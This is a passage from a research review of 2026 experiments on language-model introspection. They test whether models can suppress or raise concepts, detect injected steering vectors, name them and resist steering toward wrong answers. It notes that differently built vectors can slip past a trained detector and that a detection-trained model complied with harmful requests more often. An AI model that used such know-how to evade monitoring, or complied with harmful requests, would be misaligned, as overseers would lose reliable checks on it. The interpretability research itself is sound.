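| Model | Rise when told to think about it (d′) | Fall below baseline when told not to (d′) | Agreement with the four intensities (1 = perfect) |
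|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.96 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.12 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6.08 | 0.17 | 0.94 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 3.27 | 0.23 | 0.85 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.38 | 1.45 | 0.70 |

Most models could raise a concept a great deal and set its level fairly well, but hardly any pushed it below baseline. Gemma 4 31B had the highest suppression score, 1.45. Even the small positive scores are slightly too high, because picking the best layer will produce a positive score when there is no real effect.

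A score near zero can be a success. The baseline is a sentence about, say, a crowded bus, in which bread is barely represented, so a model that reads the word "bread" and returns to that level has followed the instruction. The scores do not show whether a model can reduce a concept that is strongly active for some other reason, which a steered model would have to do.

Whether models reach the baseline depends partly on the measure. Lindsey used cosine similarity, which captures only the direction of the activations, while Kowalski and colleagues multiplied cosine similarity by the activations' length. In Gemma 3 27B, the activations still pointed somewhat towards the forbidden concept in later layers, but they became shorter, which brought the combined measure close to baseline.

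The control was also coarse. Models could concentrate a concept in one part of a sentence, most reliably at the end, but no model could confine it to a particular layer. Gemma 3 27B could still keep the concept raised during a harder task, factoring polynomials of increasing difficulty, although the effect shrank and was uncertain for the hardest problems. Thinking about the concept did not make its answers less accurate.

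Larger and newer models were not generally better. The small Llama 3.1 8B had the best overall score, and in five of seven model families the newest model scored lowest. The forum post *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs* suggests that newer models may do this kind of thinking somewhere the test does not measure. In a related objection, a reader of the post argued that a model that has to avoid bread must keep some record of what it is avoiding, and that this record may point in a different direction from the ordinary concept of bread, in which case the concept would still be present in another form.

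### "Damn"

Gurnee and colleagues found what looks like a model detecting its own lack of control. They told Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence without thinking about the Golden Gate Bridge. It copied the sentence perfectly, but the J-lens showed "bridge" and "damn". Across 40 concepts that the model was told not to think about, words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93 percent of trials and "damn" in 82 percent. In the base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, the figures were 17 and 30 percent. Neither kind of word appeared when the instruction was to think about the concept.

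If these words mean what they seem to mean, the model detects that it has failed to suppress a thought but cannot do anything about it, and its text shows no sign of the failure or the detection. Gurnee and colleagues offer this reading only tentatively. The words might instead be a reaction to the instruction, since telling someone not to think about something suggests that they will fail. Comparing failed trials with successful ones would help to distinguish the two explanations, but suppression almost never succeeded with these prompts.

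### Control without a named concept

In all of these tests, the prompt names the concept, and that alone puts it into the activations. Neurofeedback avoids naming the concept. In the human version, people watch a signal computed from their brain activity and learn to raise or lower it. Earlier research had reported that language models can learn to control their activations in a similar way, but Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, objected that anyone reading the prompt could have worked out the target. When they removed that possibility, the models showed no reliable control.

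In *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation for the earlier result. They asked models to write sentences that would raise or lower a score computed from their activations, and showed them the score after each sentence. After 20 turns, Gemma-4-31B had moved its score by 24 points on a scale where ordinary sentences span about 100. But its sentences moved other models' scores by similar amounts when those models were given them to read. Gemma had apparently learned which sentences move the score in the requested direction, which it could do without access to its own activations.

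They then fixed the sentence, so that the model could change only how it processed it. Each session had a comparison session with random scores, which gives the effect of real feedback, τ. The measure of control is how much that effect differs between the two instructions:

control = τ(told to raise) − τ(told to lower)

Seven of ten models showed none after 30 turns. The other three showed real but tiny effects. Gemma-4-31B managed only 0.4 points, while Qwen3.6-27B reached 1.1 and Qwen3.5-27B reached 1.8. Curiously, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B both scored poorly overall when Kowalski and colleagues named the concept for them. Learning to move an unexplained number may be quite a different skill from following an instruction to think about bread.

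### Training Gemma to detect injections

If an LLM used the same model of its own activations to notice a concept and to control it, training it to do one might improve its ability to do the other. Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman tested this with Gemma 3 27B in *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*. They used LoRA to train one version to report whether a concept was present, and another to both report and name it. They injected the concept vector at strength 1, and only while the model read the prompt, so that, unlike in Lindsey's experiment, the vector was not steering the answer. They also used separate prompts to ask whether a concept was present and which concept it was.

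After training, each version detected every injection in tests on 50 concepts it had never seen, and made no false claims. Before training, when told to answer briefly, Gemma had claimed an injection in 37.2 percent of trials that contained one and 75.4 percent of those that didn't. The version trained on names identified 84.6 percent of the injected concepts. The version trained only to detect injections identified just 2.6 percent, even though it detected all of them.

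To measure control, Thompson and colleagues had the models copy a sentence about an old photograph while thinking, or not thinking, about each concept. They averaged the difference in cosine similarity over the tokens of the sentence:

D = average of [cos(pᵢ, v) − cos(nᵢ, v)]

where pᵢ and nᵢ are the activations at token i under the two instructions. Control improved slightly after detection training (p = 0.12) and declined slightly after identification training (p = 0.06). Neither change was statistically significant.

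That is some, but not strong, evidence against a shared ability. The test used a single sentence and could have missed a real but modest improvement. Because D combines the two instructions, it also can't show whether a model became better at raising a concept and worse at suppressing it. But the result does rule out fairly well that a model gains a large amount of control by becoming perfect at detecting injections.

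Thompson and colleagues also asked the models about properties of an injected concept, while telling them not to name it. The version trained only on detection called all six test concepts living, including concrete and spears. The version trained to name concepts sometimes named the concept anyway, answering "Popes" when asked whether the thing was living or nonliving. This is weak evidence about whether it could have withheld the name, because there were so few examples and its training had rewarded naming.

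### What models can do when nothing forces their words

When no vector was pushing the output, these models had little trouble controlling what they wrote, and they could copy a sentence faithfully while representing something unrelated to it. Nearly every model can strengthen its representation of a concept that the prompt names, and this is the most dependable of the internal abilities. Models are less able to weaken one, and mostly just cancel the effect of having read the word. Claude also disowns misplaced words fairly well, unless someone has altered its earlier activations. Noticing an injected concept is much less reliable. The best of these Claude models did so in about one trial in five, though special training can make a smaller model excellent at it.

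Control therefore looks better than noticing here, the opposite of what one would expect from the anarchic hand, but the comparison is unfair because the prompt names the concept only in the tests of control. None of these experiments tested the harder task a steered model would face, which is to find an unnamed concept and suppress it while the vector keeps adding it back.

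## Whether such reports depend on the internal state

Adding a vector to a model's activations could make the model report an injected thought without detecting anything about its own state. The simplest possibility is that the disturbance makes the model more likely to say "yes" to any question.

### A general push towards "yes"

Lindsey checked for this with unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater, and Claude did not start saying yes. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, ran a similar check on the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B and got the opposite result. They added a concept vector while Llama read one sentence, then asked whether it had detected an injected thought there. Instead of waiting for an answer, they compared the model's raw scores (logits) for the two possible replies:

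ΔL = logit("YES") − logit("NO")

Without an injection, ΔL was −3.96, a clear preference for "no". The strongest injection at the first layer raised it by 3.19. Counting any rise above the baseline as a detection gives an accuracy of 97.3 percent, although on average Llama would still have answered "no". But the same injection raised ΔL by 3.22 when the question was about an obvious falsehood. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts for the two questions had a correlation of 0.999, so introspection isn't needed to explain the rise.

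*Introspection or entropy?*, a forum post on 14 open-weight models, suggests that injection shrinks the gap between the "yes" and "no" scores, whichever is higher, rather than pushing models towards "yes". Injection made models less sure that the Earth is not flat, and made several of them less sure that it is round. Some models moved the other way, so the pattern is clearer across questions than across models. Still, it exposes a weakness in Lindsey's check, which counted "yes" answers. A shift large enough to flip a weak "no" about injected thoughts could leave an extremely firm "no" about breathing underwater unchanged.

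In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) used closer controls on two very large models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. During an injection, they asked Qwen whether it felt as though it had hands, and whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At one of the better settings, it said yes to the first question in 29 percent of trials and to the second in 16.3 percent. At many layers, it was also as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. These results show a bias towards "yes" on questions of this kind. At some layers, however, Qwen reported an injection in itself more often than it answered yes to any of the control questions, and neither model claimed an injection in 80 runs without one.

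Asking a question that can't be answered "yes" avoids the problem. Hahami and colleagues also gave Llama ten numbered sentences, injected a vector into one and asked which it was. Llama chose correctly in up to 88 percent of trials, compared with 10 percent by chance. When two sentences received injections of different strength, it picked the stronger one up to 83 percent of the time. Both abilities disappeared when the injection came after the first several layers. Some information about the injection therefore reaches even this small model's answers, though its yes-or-no replies don't show it.

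Finding the altered sentence may be an easy task, though. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave a nine-sentence version to OLMo 3 32B, whose developers publish copies from every stage of training. Early in training, a probe on the model's activations found the altered sentence in 98.3 percent of trials, while the model's own answers were at chance. In the finished base model, the probe was right in 99.1 percent of trials and the model in 89.6 percent. A probe could do better than chance even in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The injected vector was four times as long as a typical activation, and attention spreads the effect of such a large change to later tokens whether or not the network uses it. The model then only has to learn to read a signal that is already easy to find, which requires much less than inspecting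 its own computation.

### Telling an injection from an odd prompt

In Lindsey's experiment, "my activations have changed" and "something here is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so a model that does detect something and correctly answers "yes" could be reporting either. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) separated the two by adding a "gaslight" condition. In this condition, the activations were left alone, but the prompt opened with a long passage telling the model that it was obsessed with, for example, sushi and that everything it said had to relate to sushi.

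When Gemma 3 27B could answer only that there was or was not an injection, it reported one in 10.9 percent of the trials that had one, 48.5 percent of the gaslight trials and none of the normal trials. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B also mistook the gaslight prompts for injections.

That test is a little unfair, because it gave the models no option to answer that the prompt was the odd part. Singh and colleagues therefore added prompt manipulation as a third option. With one wording of the question, Llama 3.1 70B answered as follows.

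| What the researchers did | Llama reported nothing | Llama reported an injection | Llama reported a manipulated prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Added the gaslight text | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Singh and colleagues count this as a failure, and for practical purposes it is. When there was an injection, Llama attributed the disturbance to the prompt almost as often as to the injection. Still, it reported an injection more than twice as often when there was one as when there was only strange text, so the failure is not total. Some of that difference may be luck, because the researchers show results for the best of many layers and strengths, and with another wording Llama was close to chance.

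Zou and colleagues count a report of an internal anomaly as introspective if it meets Lindsey's conditions, so they do not treat anomaly detection as a rival to introspection. That seems reasonable, and a general sense that something is wrong could be useful to a steered model. Confusing a steering vector with an instruction matters more once the model has to act. It should probably talk about sushi if the user has told it to, but it should resist if a vector is pushing it towards the subject. A model that can't distinguish these cases can't determine whether its behaviour needs correcting.

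### Detection followed by "apple"

Lederman and Mahowald used 821 concepts to test whether a model that detects an injection has any access to its content. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen claimed to detect an injection in 53.9 percent of coherent answers but named the right concept in only 13.9 percent. It named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8 percent of these wrong answers were "apple". The larger Llama also guessed "apple" more than any other wrong word, though less often than Qwen did.

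Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97 percent when simply asked to name a word, so its wrong guesses look like defaults, with no trace of the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is content-agnostic. They think the model detects that something has happened and then has to produce a word, and that it produces the right one mainly because the injected vector still makes that word more likely.

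Their other experiments fit this view fairly well. When they prefilled the model's earlier reply with the injected word ("Bread" instead of the usual "Ok"), the model became much better at naming the concept but only somewhat better at detecting the injection. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into Qwen's answer, while correct ones came after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer, as one would expect if the vector took time to overcome the default.

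The evidence that naming depends on continued steering is more mixed. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected it about as often as before. It mentioned the concept much less if the injection was at layer 50 or later, but not significantly less if it was between layers 20 and 40, and detection was best at layer 30. At those earlier layers, the name must have come from something the injection left in the stored keys and values. That could still have made Qwen more likely to say the word without recognising the concept.

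The wrong guesses may also look more random than they are. The researchers told the automatic grader to be extremely lenient about what counted as the right concept, so it may have counted near misses as correct rather than as errors. And when Gurnee and colleagues injected concepts only while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was reading, it named most of them, which suggests that access to content varies between models. It is safer to conclude that a model can detect an injected concept without being able to identify it.

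### How Gemma stops saying "no"

Macar and colleagues looked for the mechanism inside Gemma 3 27B in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. They injected concepts at layer 37 of 62 and studied the later MLPs through transcoders, which are readable substitutes similar to those behind Claude's attribution graph. Their account has four steps:

1. The injected vector disturbs the residual stream at layer 37.
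2. In the next few layers, features that they call evidence carriers become active. Each responds to a push in its own preferred direction, and responds more as the push gets stronger. Some are related to the concept, such as a feature for geological terms when the concept is granite. Others are generic, such as features for interjections.
3. The evidence carriers suppress a second group, the gates, which lie mostly between layers 45 and 61. The gates promote the answer "No" and are most active when there is no injection.
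4. With the gates suppressed, the default "No" loses its support and Gemma can say that it detects a thought.

The evidence for the gates is good. When the researchers returned the leading gates to their normal activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. When they copied the suppressed values into a run without an injection, Gemma claimed to detect a thought in up to 25.1 percent of trials. The role of the evidence carriers is harder to establish because there are hundreds of thousands of them. Switching them all off roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate, but no small group had much effect on detection.

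To separate detection from identification, Macar and colleagues also began Gemma's answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought" and left it to name the concept. It named the concept correctly in 57.7 percent of these trials, and in 46.2 percent after the researchers restored the gates. So Gemma could often name a concept when it would rarely have claimed to notice one. The two abilities also depend on different layers. Detection worked best when the concept was injected in the middle of the network, whereas naming kept improving as the injection moved towards the output.

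Detection by this mechanism depends on more than how far a vector points along a single "yes" direction. Otherwise, at most one of two opposite vectors could trigger it. The researchers took pairs of concepts, A and B, and steered Gemma with the difference between their vectors in both directions, A − B and B − A. For concepts that Gemma usually detected, both directions triggered detection in 23.3 percent of pairs. The features that most strongly promote "Yes" also had no measurable effect on detection.

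However, the account may be closer to the one in *Introspection or entropy?* than it first appears. Many of the gates are features that are active during or just before negative answers in general. An injection that suppresses them could therefore weaken Gemma's "no" to other questions too, much as the forum post describes. Researchers could test how specific the gates are to questions about Gemma's own state by restoring them while asking an injected Gemma whether the Earth is flat.

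Macar and colleagues also found that Gemma's base model reports detecting a thought in about 40 percent of trials, whether or not there is one. In OLMo, the ability to distinguish the two cases first appears after direct preference optimization, a stage of training that contrasts preferred answers with rejected ones. Training on the preferred answers alone did not produce it. Preference data on any subject worked to some extent, but it isn't clear why the contrast matters.

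Gemma's caution also makes it report fewer injections than it can detect. Removing the direction in its activations that produces refusals raised detection at a moderate injection strength from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, while false claims rose from zero to 7.3 percent. Training a single constant vector to encourage accurate reports raised detection by 74.7 percentage points on new concepts, with no false claims. An unmodified Gemma's failure to report an injection is therefore weak evidence that it has no information about the injection.

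### Sham runs, random changes and an outside reader

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, sets three comparisons that a report has to beat. The first is a sham run, in which the model gets the same questions but no change to its activations. The second uses a random change adjusted to disturb the output as much as the real one, so that a model gets no credit for noticing general damage. The third is an observer, a separate copy of the model that sees only the visible text. If the observer does as well as the altered model, a reader could have worked out everything in the report from that text.

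Ferrara tested eight open-weight models of up to 15 billion parameters and scored their reports by the area under the ROC curve:

AUROC = P(g_altered > g_sham) + ½ P(g_altered = g_sham)

Here g is how strongly a report claims a change, and guessing gives 0.5. In 11,216 pairs of runs from two of the models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, the result was 0.5007. Ferrara calculates that the true advantage over guessing is below 0.15 percentage points. That bound is less firm than it looks, because counting unreadable answers as "no change" instead of dropping them moves the estimate by far more than 0.0007, to below 0.5. Either way, the reports were useless for detecting a change.

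The models' activations nevertheless contained information about the change. A probe on the activations distinguished altered runs from sham runs with 95.8 percent accuracy in Qwen and 75 percent in Mistral, and made no errors on the test runs at several later layers. A version of Qwen that Ferrara had fine-tuned to report such changes classified all 200 test runs correctly. The ordinary Qwen always answered that nothing had changed, but it gave lower confidence in that answer when something had (AUROC 0.647). Ferrara concludes that the failure occurs between the internal state and the model's verbal report.

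This does not contradict the results from Claude or the larger Gemma. Ferrara's models were small, and the changes made to them did not represent any concept. Claude had also been poor at noticing random vectors. The stricter comparisons were also weaker than the design called for. Ferrara matched the random change closely for only one model, and used the weakest of the three observers in the design. Better versions of these controls would not have changed the result, since no model could beat even the sham runs, but they would matter a great deal for a model that appeared to succeed.

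### Reporting where the change was

Zou and colleagues asked models which of ten labelled positions an injection had altered, if any. Averaged over six ways of labelling the positions, Gemma 3 12B was right in 66 percent of injected trials, Qwen3-4B in 54 percent and Llama 3.1 8B in 44 percent. The researchers used only the 300 concepts that worked best in a preliminary test, so these rates are higher than they would be for an arbitrary concept. Llama was also unreliable when nothing had been injected. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, it correctly answered "none" only 13 percent of the time.

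Two controls are relevant to Singh and colleagues' objection. When the concept word itself replaced a token in the list, without an injection, the models rarely named its position. When random vectors of the same size were injected, the models scored below chance. So neither an odd word in the text nor the size of the injected vector alone explains the results on this task.

Zou and colleagues traced the answers to two groups of attention heads. In the middle layers, 32 "gate" heads affect whether the model reports any position. In a later layer, one or two "router" heads attend to the token just after the altered one. When the researchers redirected the routers' attention to another candidate, the models most often gave that position instead. When they reset the gate heads to their values from a normal run, the models tended to answer "none", even though the routers still carried the location.

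Macar and colleagues, by contrast, found that no single attention head mattered much in the larger Gemma and located the gates in the MLPs. The difference may come from the task, since information here has to travel from the altered token to the place where the model answers, and only attention can move it. But both studies found one process that affects whether the model reports a change and another that supplies the details.

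### Accurate reports that bypass the state

A report about an internal state can also be right without depending on that state. Singh and colleagues re-examined an earlier test in which models learned to predict labels computed from their own activations. A simple classifier predicted the labels just as well from the input words alone, so the models may have based their predictions on the text rather than on their activations.

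Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) show in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* that training can produce the same problem. They fine-tuned small models to report their own internal quantities, such as one neuron's activation at the word "hello". After ordinary fine-tuning on correct values, the reports closely tracked the true activations on new text. But when the researchers replaced a neuron's activation with another number during the run, the reports mostly failed to follow the new value for neurons in later layers. The models had learned to predict the activation from words that tend to accompany high values, a shortcut that Tang and colleagues call causal bypass.

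Their remedy is to include altered values in the training:

L = w·L_natural + (1 − w)·L_altered + β·L_KL

The first term penalises errors about the neuron's natural activation, and the second penalises errors about values the researchers substituted. The weight w balances the two, and the last term keeps the model close to its original behaviour. After this training, the reports followed the substituted values much better and remained accurate about natural ones. They were also more reliable on unfamiliar text, such as Bengali. The skill transferred to new positions in the text but not to neurons or layers absent from training.

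Testing both natural and substituted values also separates bypass from anomaly detection. A model that is right only about natural values is using a shortcut (bypass), and one that is right only about substituted values is probably reacting to the interference (anomaly detection). Almost every injection experiment tests only substituted values, so a model could report injected vectors very well and still have no access to the states it produces by itself, including whatever made Claude write 48.

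Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for bypass without altering the state that the model describes. They trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for fictional characters, such as which washing machine Gregor Samsa should buy, according to hidden weights on attributes such as price and noise. The model never saw the weights and was not trained to describe them. At an early checkpoint, its choices followed the weights well (a correlation of 0.82), but its descriptions of the weights hardly matched its choices (0.25). By a later checkpoint, the correlation between its descriptions and its choices had risen to 0.83.

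Atkinson and colleagues then measured which parts of the added weights contributed to choosing and which to describing in 32 pairs of models, with one model in each pair built on the early checkpoint and the other on the late one. The two patterns of contribution had an average cosine similarity of 0.34 in the models that described their choices accurately, compared with 0.08 in the others. In the accurate models, both tasks relied most on layer 38, while the inaccurate models relied most on layer 49 to choose and layer 38 to describe. Accurate reports therefore seem to share a cause with the behaviour they describe. The evidence concerns stable preferences instilled by training, so it may not apply to a disturbance that begins halfway through an answer.

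### What an alarm could correct

In the best cases, these models can detect a strong disturbance to their activations and can sometimes say where or what it was. The better experiments show that a bias towards answering "yes" cannot fully explain these reports. The reports count as monitoring in a loose version of Nelson and Narens's sense, because they carry information about the model's processing, but they do more to signal a disturbance than to describe it.

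Singh and colleagues would not call such reports introspection in a strong sense. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the length of an activation vector exceeds a threshold. The rule would be accurate and its output would depend on the internal state, but nothing in it would represent that state as the model's own. They suggest that one sign of stronger introspection would be the model using the signal for other purposes, such as hedging its answers or controlling what it does. This is close to Kammerer and Frankish's definition. None of the experiments on injected thoughts tested for such uses.

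A signal that something is wrong also lacks most of the information needed to correct it. If steering has changed h to h + αv, the network must subtract αv to undo it, which requires knowing both its direction and its size. Gemma's main gate becomes less active for a push in either of two opposite directions, so its activity cannot indicate which way to push back. The evidence carriers contain some information about direction, but researchers have traced their influence only as far as the report. Even a signal with the right information would have to reach the computations that choose each later word for as long as the steering lasts.

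Some responses need no such detail. A person who hears a smoke alarm can leave the building without knowing what is burning, and a model could stop, reread the question or warn the user. Luria's patient sometimes knew that she had made an error but could not say what it was, which at least gave her a reason to try again. Researchers could test directly whether an internal alarm can prompt a language model to do the same. They could suppress the gates while Gemma is partway through an ordinary answer and see whether it stops to check its work. If it carried on as before, the alarm would be connected to little besides the answer "yes".

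## Models trained to detect steering that do not resist it

Untrained models miss most injected vectors, so one that fails to correct for a vector may not have detected it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa addressed this problem by training models to detect injections, and the best of them did so almost every time. When steered towards wrong answers to factual questions, the trained models gave those answers more often than the untrained versions did. The trained models therefore seem to detect steering without being able to resist it. But the protocol includes no question about steering on the trials where it misled the models, and the training had also made them worse at ordinary tasks.

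### Four kinds of training trial

The researchers made their vectors much as Lindsey did, using 152 words for everyday things, such as tables and bottles, for comparison. They added each vector only at the last token of the prompt, about two thirds of the way through the network. A model that reports an injection straight after that token can't have detected it by reading its own words.

They used LoRA to fine-tune seven open-weight models on a mixture of trials.

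| Trial | Share | What the researchers did | Response they trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 50% | Injected a concept and asked about injected thoughts | Report the injection and name the concept |
| Mismatched | 25% | Injected one concept while the prompt suggested another | Name the injected concept, not the suggested one |
| Noise | 12.5% | Injected a random vector of the same length | Say that there is no injected thought |
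| Clean | 12.5% | Injected nothing | Say that there is no injected thought |

Without the mismatched trials, a model could learn to repeat whatever concept the question mentions. The noise trials discourage it from treating every large disturbance as an injected thought, but they also teach it to deny a real disturbance, since one of the stock denials in the training set was "My activation space appears normal." So the models learned to detect vectors that resemble concepts, which is a narrower skill than detecting interference.

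The trials covered 500 concepts at strengths from 0.5 to 16. The researchers mixed in an equal number of ordinary requests without injections to preserve the models' other abilities.

### Detecting 121 new concepts

The test concepts were absent from training and ranged from "violin" and "betrayal" to chess notation and the Swahili word for bread. Qwen 2.5 32B detected the most injections (95.5 percent) and named the concept in 71.2 percent. Gemma 2 9B detected 90.8 percent and named the concept in 78.2 percent. Llama 3 8B detected the fewest, at 43.3 percent. Before training, no model had detected more than 8.1 percent.

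The models' false-alarm rate is low but probably not zero. No model claimed an injection on any of the 125 clean trials, but a model with a true rate of 1 percent would have more than a one-in-four chance of the same result. In a separate check of the injection's position in the prompt, Gemma made false claims in 4 to 6 percent of clean trials.

Gemma correctly rejected 94 percent of random vectors, and named the injected concept in 89 percent of trials where the question suggested a different one. It was easier to mislead with a longer passage. When the prompt said that cats are wonderful and the researchers injected "dog", Gemma reported no anomalies.

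Detection also depended on how the researchers made the vector. They tried several other methods, keeping the vectors' length the same. When the vectors pointed in roughly the same direction as the training vectors (cosine similarity of about 0.7 or more), Gemma detected 64 to 96 percent of them. For three methods whose vectors had a similarity below 0.3, it detected only 1 to 9 percent. An experimenter who knew this could probably steer the trained model without triggering a report.

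### How large a push has to be

To explain why a model should be able to learn this, Fonseca Rivera and Africa treat detection as a problem of finding a signal in noise:

SNR = α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

Here α is the steering strength, v is the vector, and Σ describes how much the activations normally vary from prompt to prompt in each direction. The formula gives the size of the steering relative to the normal variation in the same direction. The larger this ratio, the easier the steering is to detect.

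Suppose a quantity in a model usually varies around its expected value with a standard deviation of 1, and an alarm goes off whenever the quantity is at least 2 above that value. Without steering, the alarm goes off about 2 percent of the time. If steering raises the quantity by 1, the alarm goes off 16 percent of the time, rising to 50 percent for an increase of 2 and 98 percent for an increase of 4. If the standard deviation were 4 instead, an engineer would have to set the alarm at 8 to keep false alarms equally rare. Steering that raised the quantity by 4 would then set it off only 16 percent of the time.

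Detection should therefore rise steeply once the push passes a certain strength. In Gemma it rose from zero at strength 0.5 to 56 percent at 1 and 94 percent at 2. This fits the formula, though almost any detector would miss weak pushes and catch strong ones. The formula also assumes that the detector has access to the activation without the push, which a model can only estimate from the prompt.

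The theory also predicts that detection depends on the direction of a vector as well as its size. Gemma's rejection of random vectors is weak evidence for this, because it had been trained to reject them. Its failure to detect vectors from the three dissimilar methods is better evidence, because it had never been trained on those.

### Steering towards wrong answers

To test resistance, the researchers took 150 factual questions from the PopQA dataset, paired each right answer with a plausible wrong one, and made a steering vector for each wrong answer. They then steered five of the models, with and without the detection training, at six strengths from 4 to 32, and counted how often each model gave the wrong answer it was steered towards.

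| Model | Injections detected after training | Steered wrong answers, original model | Steered wrong answers, trained model | Change in points (before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.8% | 14.1% | 39.6% | +25.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 34.8% | +13.6 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 50.0% | 33.0% | 45.6% | +12.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.3% | 33.0% | 42.6% | +9.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.5% | 24.2% | 28.6% | +4.3 |

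Every trained model gave the steered answer more often than its original version did. The smallest increase could be due to chance, but all five models are unlikely to have shifted in the same direction by chance. In the paper's illustration of the test, by contrast, the trained model correctly answers "Paris" under steering that misleads the original. The trained Qwen 2.5 32B also complied with harmful requests more often than the original did, with or without steering.

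Fonseca Rivera and Africa suggest that detection training may make models easier to steer. They note that the largest change was in Gemma, which they describe as the strongest detector. But Qwen 2.5 32B detected more injections than Gemma, and its score rose only about half as much. DeepSeek detected just half of the injections, and its score rose almost as much as Qwen 2.5 32B's. With five models and no clear relation between detection and the change in score, something else about the training is a more likely cause than detection itself.

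### Many vectors turning towards one direction

The researchers looked inside Gemma to find out how it produces its reports. They compared steered runs with clean ones to see how the disturbance changed from layer to layer:

Δ = h(steered) − h(clean)

At layer 28, where the vector enters, the disturbances for different concepts point in different directions. Over the next 13 layers they gradually turn towards a shared one, which the researchers call the detection direction and define as the average disturbance at the last layer. For 18 concepts absent from training, the disturbances' cosine similarity with this direction rose from about 0.2 to about 0.75. No small group of attention heads was responsible, since disabling the five most important heads in any layer changed the detection rate by less than 3 percent.

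To test whether this turning drives the report, they fitted a simple rule, Δ ≈ Av + b, that predicts the final disturbance Δ from the injected vector v. The matrix A can rotate and stretch the vector, and b is a constant shift. They then inserted the predicted disturbance directly at the last layer. Their measure of the probability of a detection report was 0.503, compared with 0.502 when the vector passed through the network normally. Inserting the original vector at the last layer gave only 0.326, no higher than the score of about 0.35 in clean runs. The report therefore seems to depend on the transformed disturbance. The measure is rough, though, because clean runs got that score even though the model almost never went on to claim an injection in them.

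The convergence of the model's activations is not very surprising, because the last layer determines the next word and the model was about to start a similar sentence in each successful run.

Singh and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may install a mechanism for one task instead of revealing a general ability. The evidence from Gemma is mixed. Training did not build the process from nothing, because the original model already transforms injected vectors in a similarly regular way. But the connection between the final disturbance and the report appears to be new, because the original model's version of that disturbance does not trigger a report in the trained model.

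Fonseca Rivera and Africa believe that Gemma turns this shared direction into words, but that nothing feeds back to cancel the vector's effect on the rest of the output. They have good evidence for the first claim but less for the second, because they traced the disturbance while Gemma was answering questions about injected thoughts, not while it was giving a wrong answer to a factual question. They could test the second claim by following a wrong-answer vector through the later layers and checking whether it shrinks more in the trained model than in the original.

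Correction is also difficult because the detection signal emerges late, at about layer 34 of 42, which leaves few layers in which it could change the first word of an answer. Once that word is produced, the signal can affect only later words, which is too late if the first word already gives the wrong answer.

Even a model that had identified the vector could push the wrong way along it, because being able to read a concept from a direction is not enough to know which way to push. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found vectors that distinguish well between text that expresses a concept and text that doesn't, yet steer the model away from the concept when added. They improved steering in 27 of 30 experiments with a method that identifies such vectors and flips their sign.

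### Garbled answers and damaged models

Part of the difference in the PopQA scores comes from how the researchers counted successful steering. Strong steering often made the original models produce nonsense. At strength 32, 55 percent of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's answers were incoherent, while the trained version remained fluent. An incoherent answer doesn't contain the steered wrong answer, so it lowers the steering success rate and makes the original model look more resistant than it was.

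In an invented example with 100 questions, the original model gives 25 right answers, 20 steered ones and 55 garbled ones, while the trained model gives 60 right answers and 40 steered ones. If only steered answers are counted, the trained model does twice as badly, although it gets more than twice as many questions right. The real trained models may have been worse on both counts, but this can't be checked because the published comparison gives only the share of steered wrong answers, not the share of right ones. The small test in *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* raises a similar problem, because its larger Gemma models avoided the steered answer only by becoming incoherent.

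The trained models may have stayed fluent because they had practised writing clear sentences while an injected vector was disturbing them, as most of their detection trials required. If so, the training did give them a little control, since they could keep producing coherent sentences, but this fluency lowers their PopQA score.

The training also damaged the models' other abilities, Gemma's most of all. The researchers measured this by applying a fraction s of the weight change LoRA had learned and testing the resulting models on MMLU (general knowledge) and GSM8K (school maths problems).

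| Fraction of the weight change applied to Gemma | Detection | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 0% | 73.9% | 82.8% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 70.9% | 78.1% |
| 0.7 | 77% | 67.0% | 66.5% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 58.0% | 33.2% |
| 1 | 95% | 51.1% | 13.0% |

A model with a weaker grasp of the right answer is easier to push towards a wrong one, and might give the wrong answer even without steering. The PopQA test had no unsteered runs, so there is no way to tell how many of the wrong answers the vector caused. Fonseca Rivera and Africa name damage from fine-tuning as one of two likely causes of their result. The other is that detection and ordinary answering use different pathways.

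Repeating the PopQA test at each fraction would help separate the effects of damage from those of detection. Between 0.9 and 1, Gemma's detection barely changes but its maths score falls by 20 points, so a jump in steered wrong answers over that range would suggest that damage was the cause. Another useful control would be a model fine-tuned on the same trials with the responses shuffled, which would probably cause similar damage without teaching the model to detect steering.

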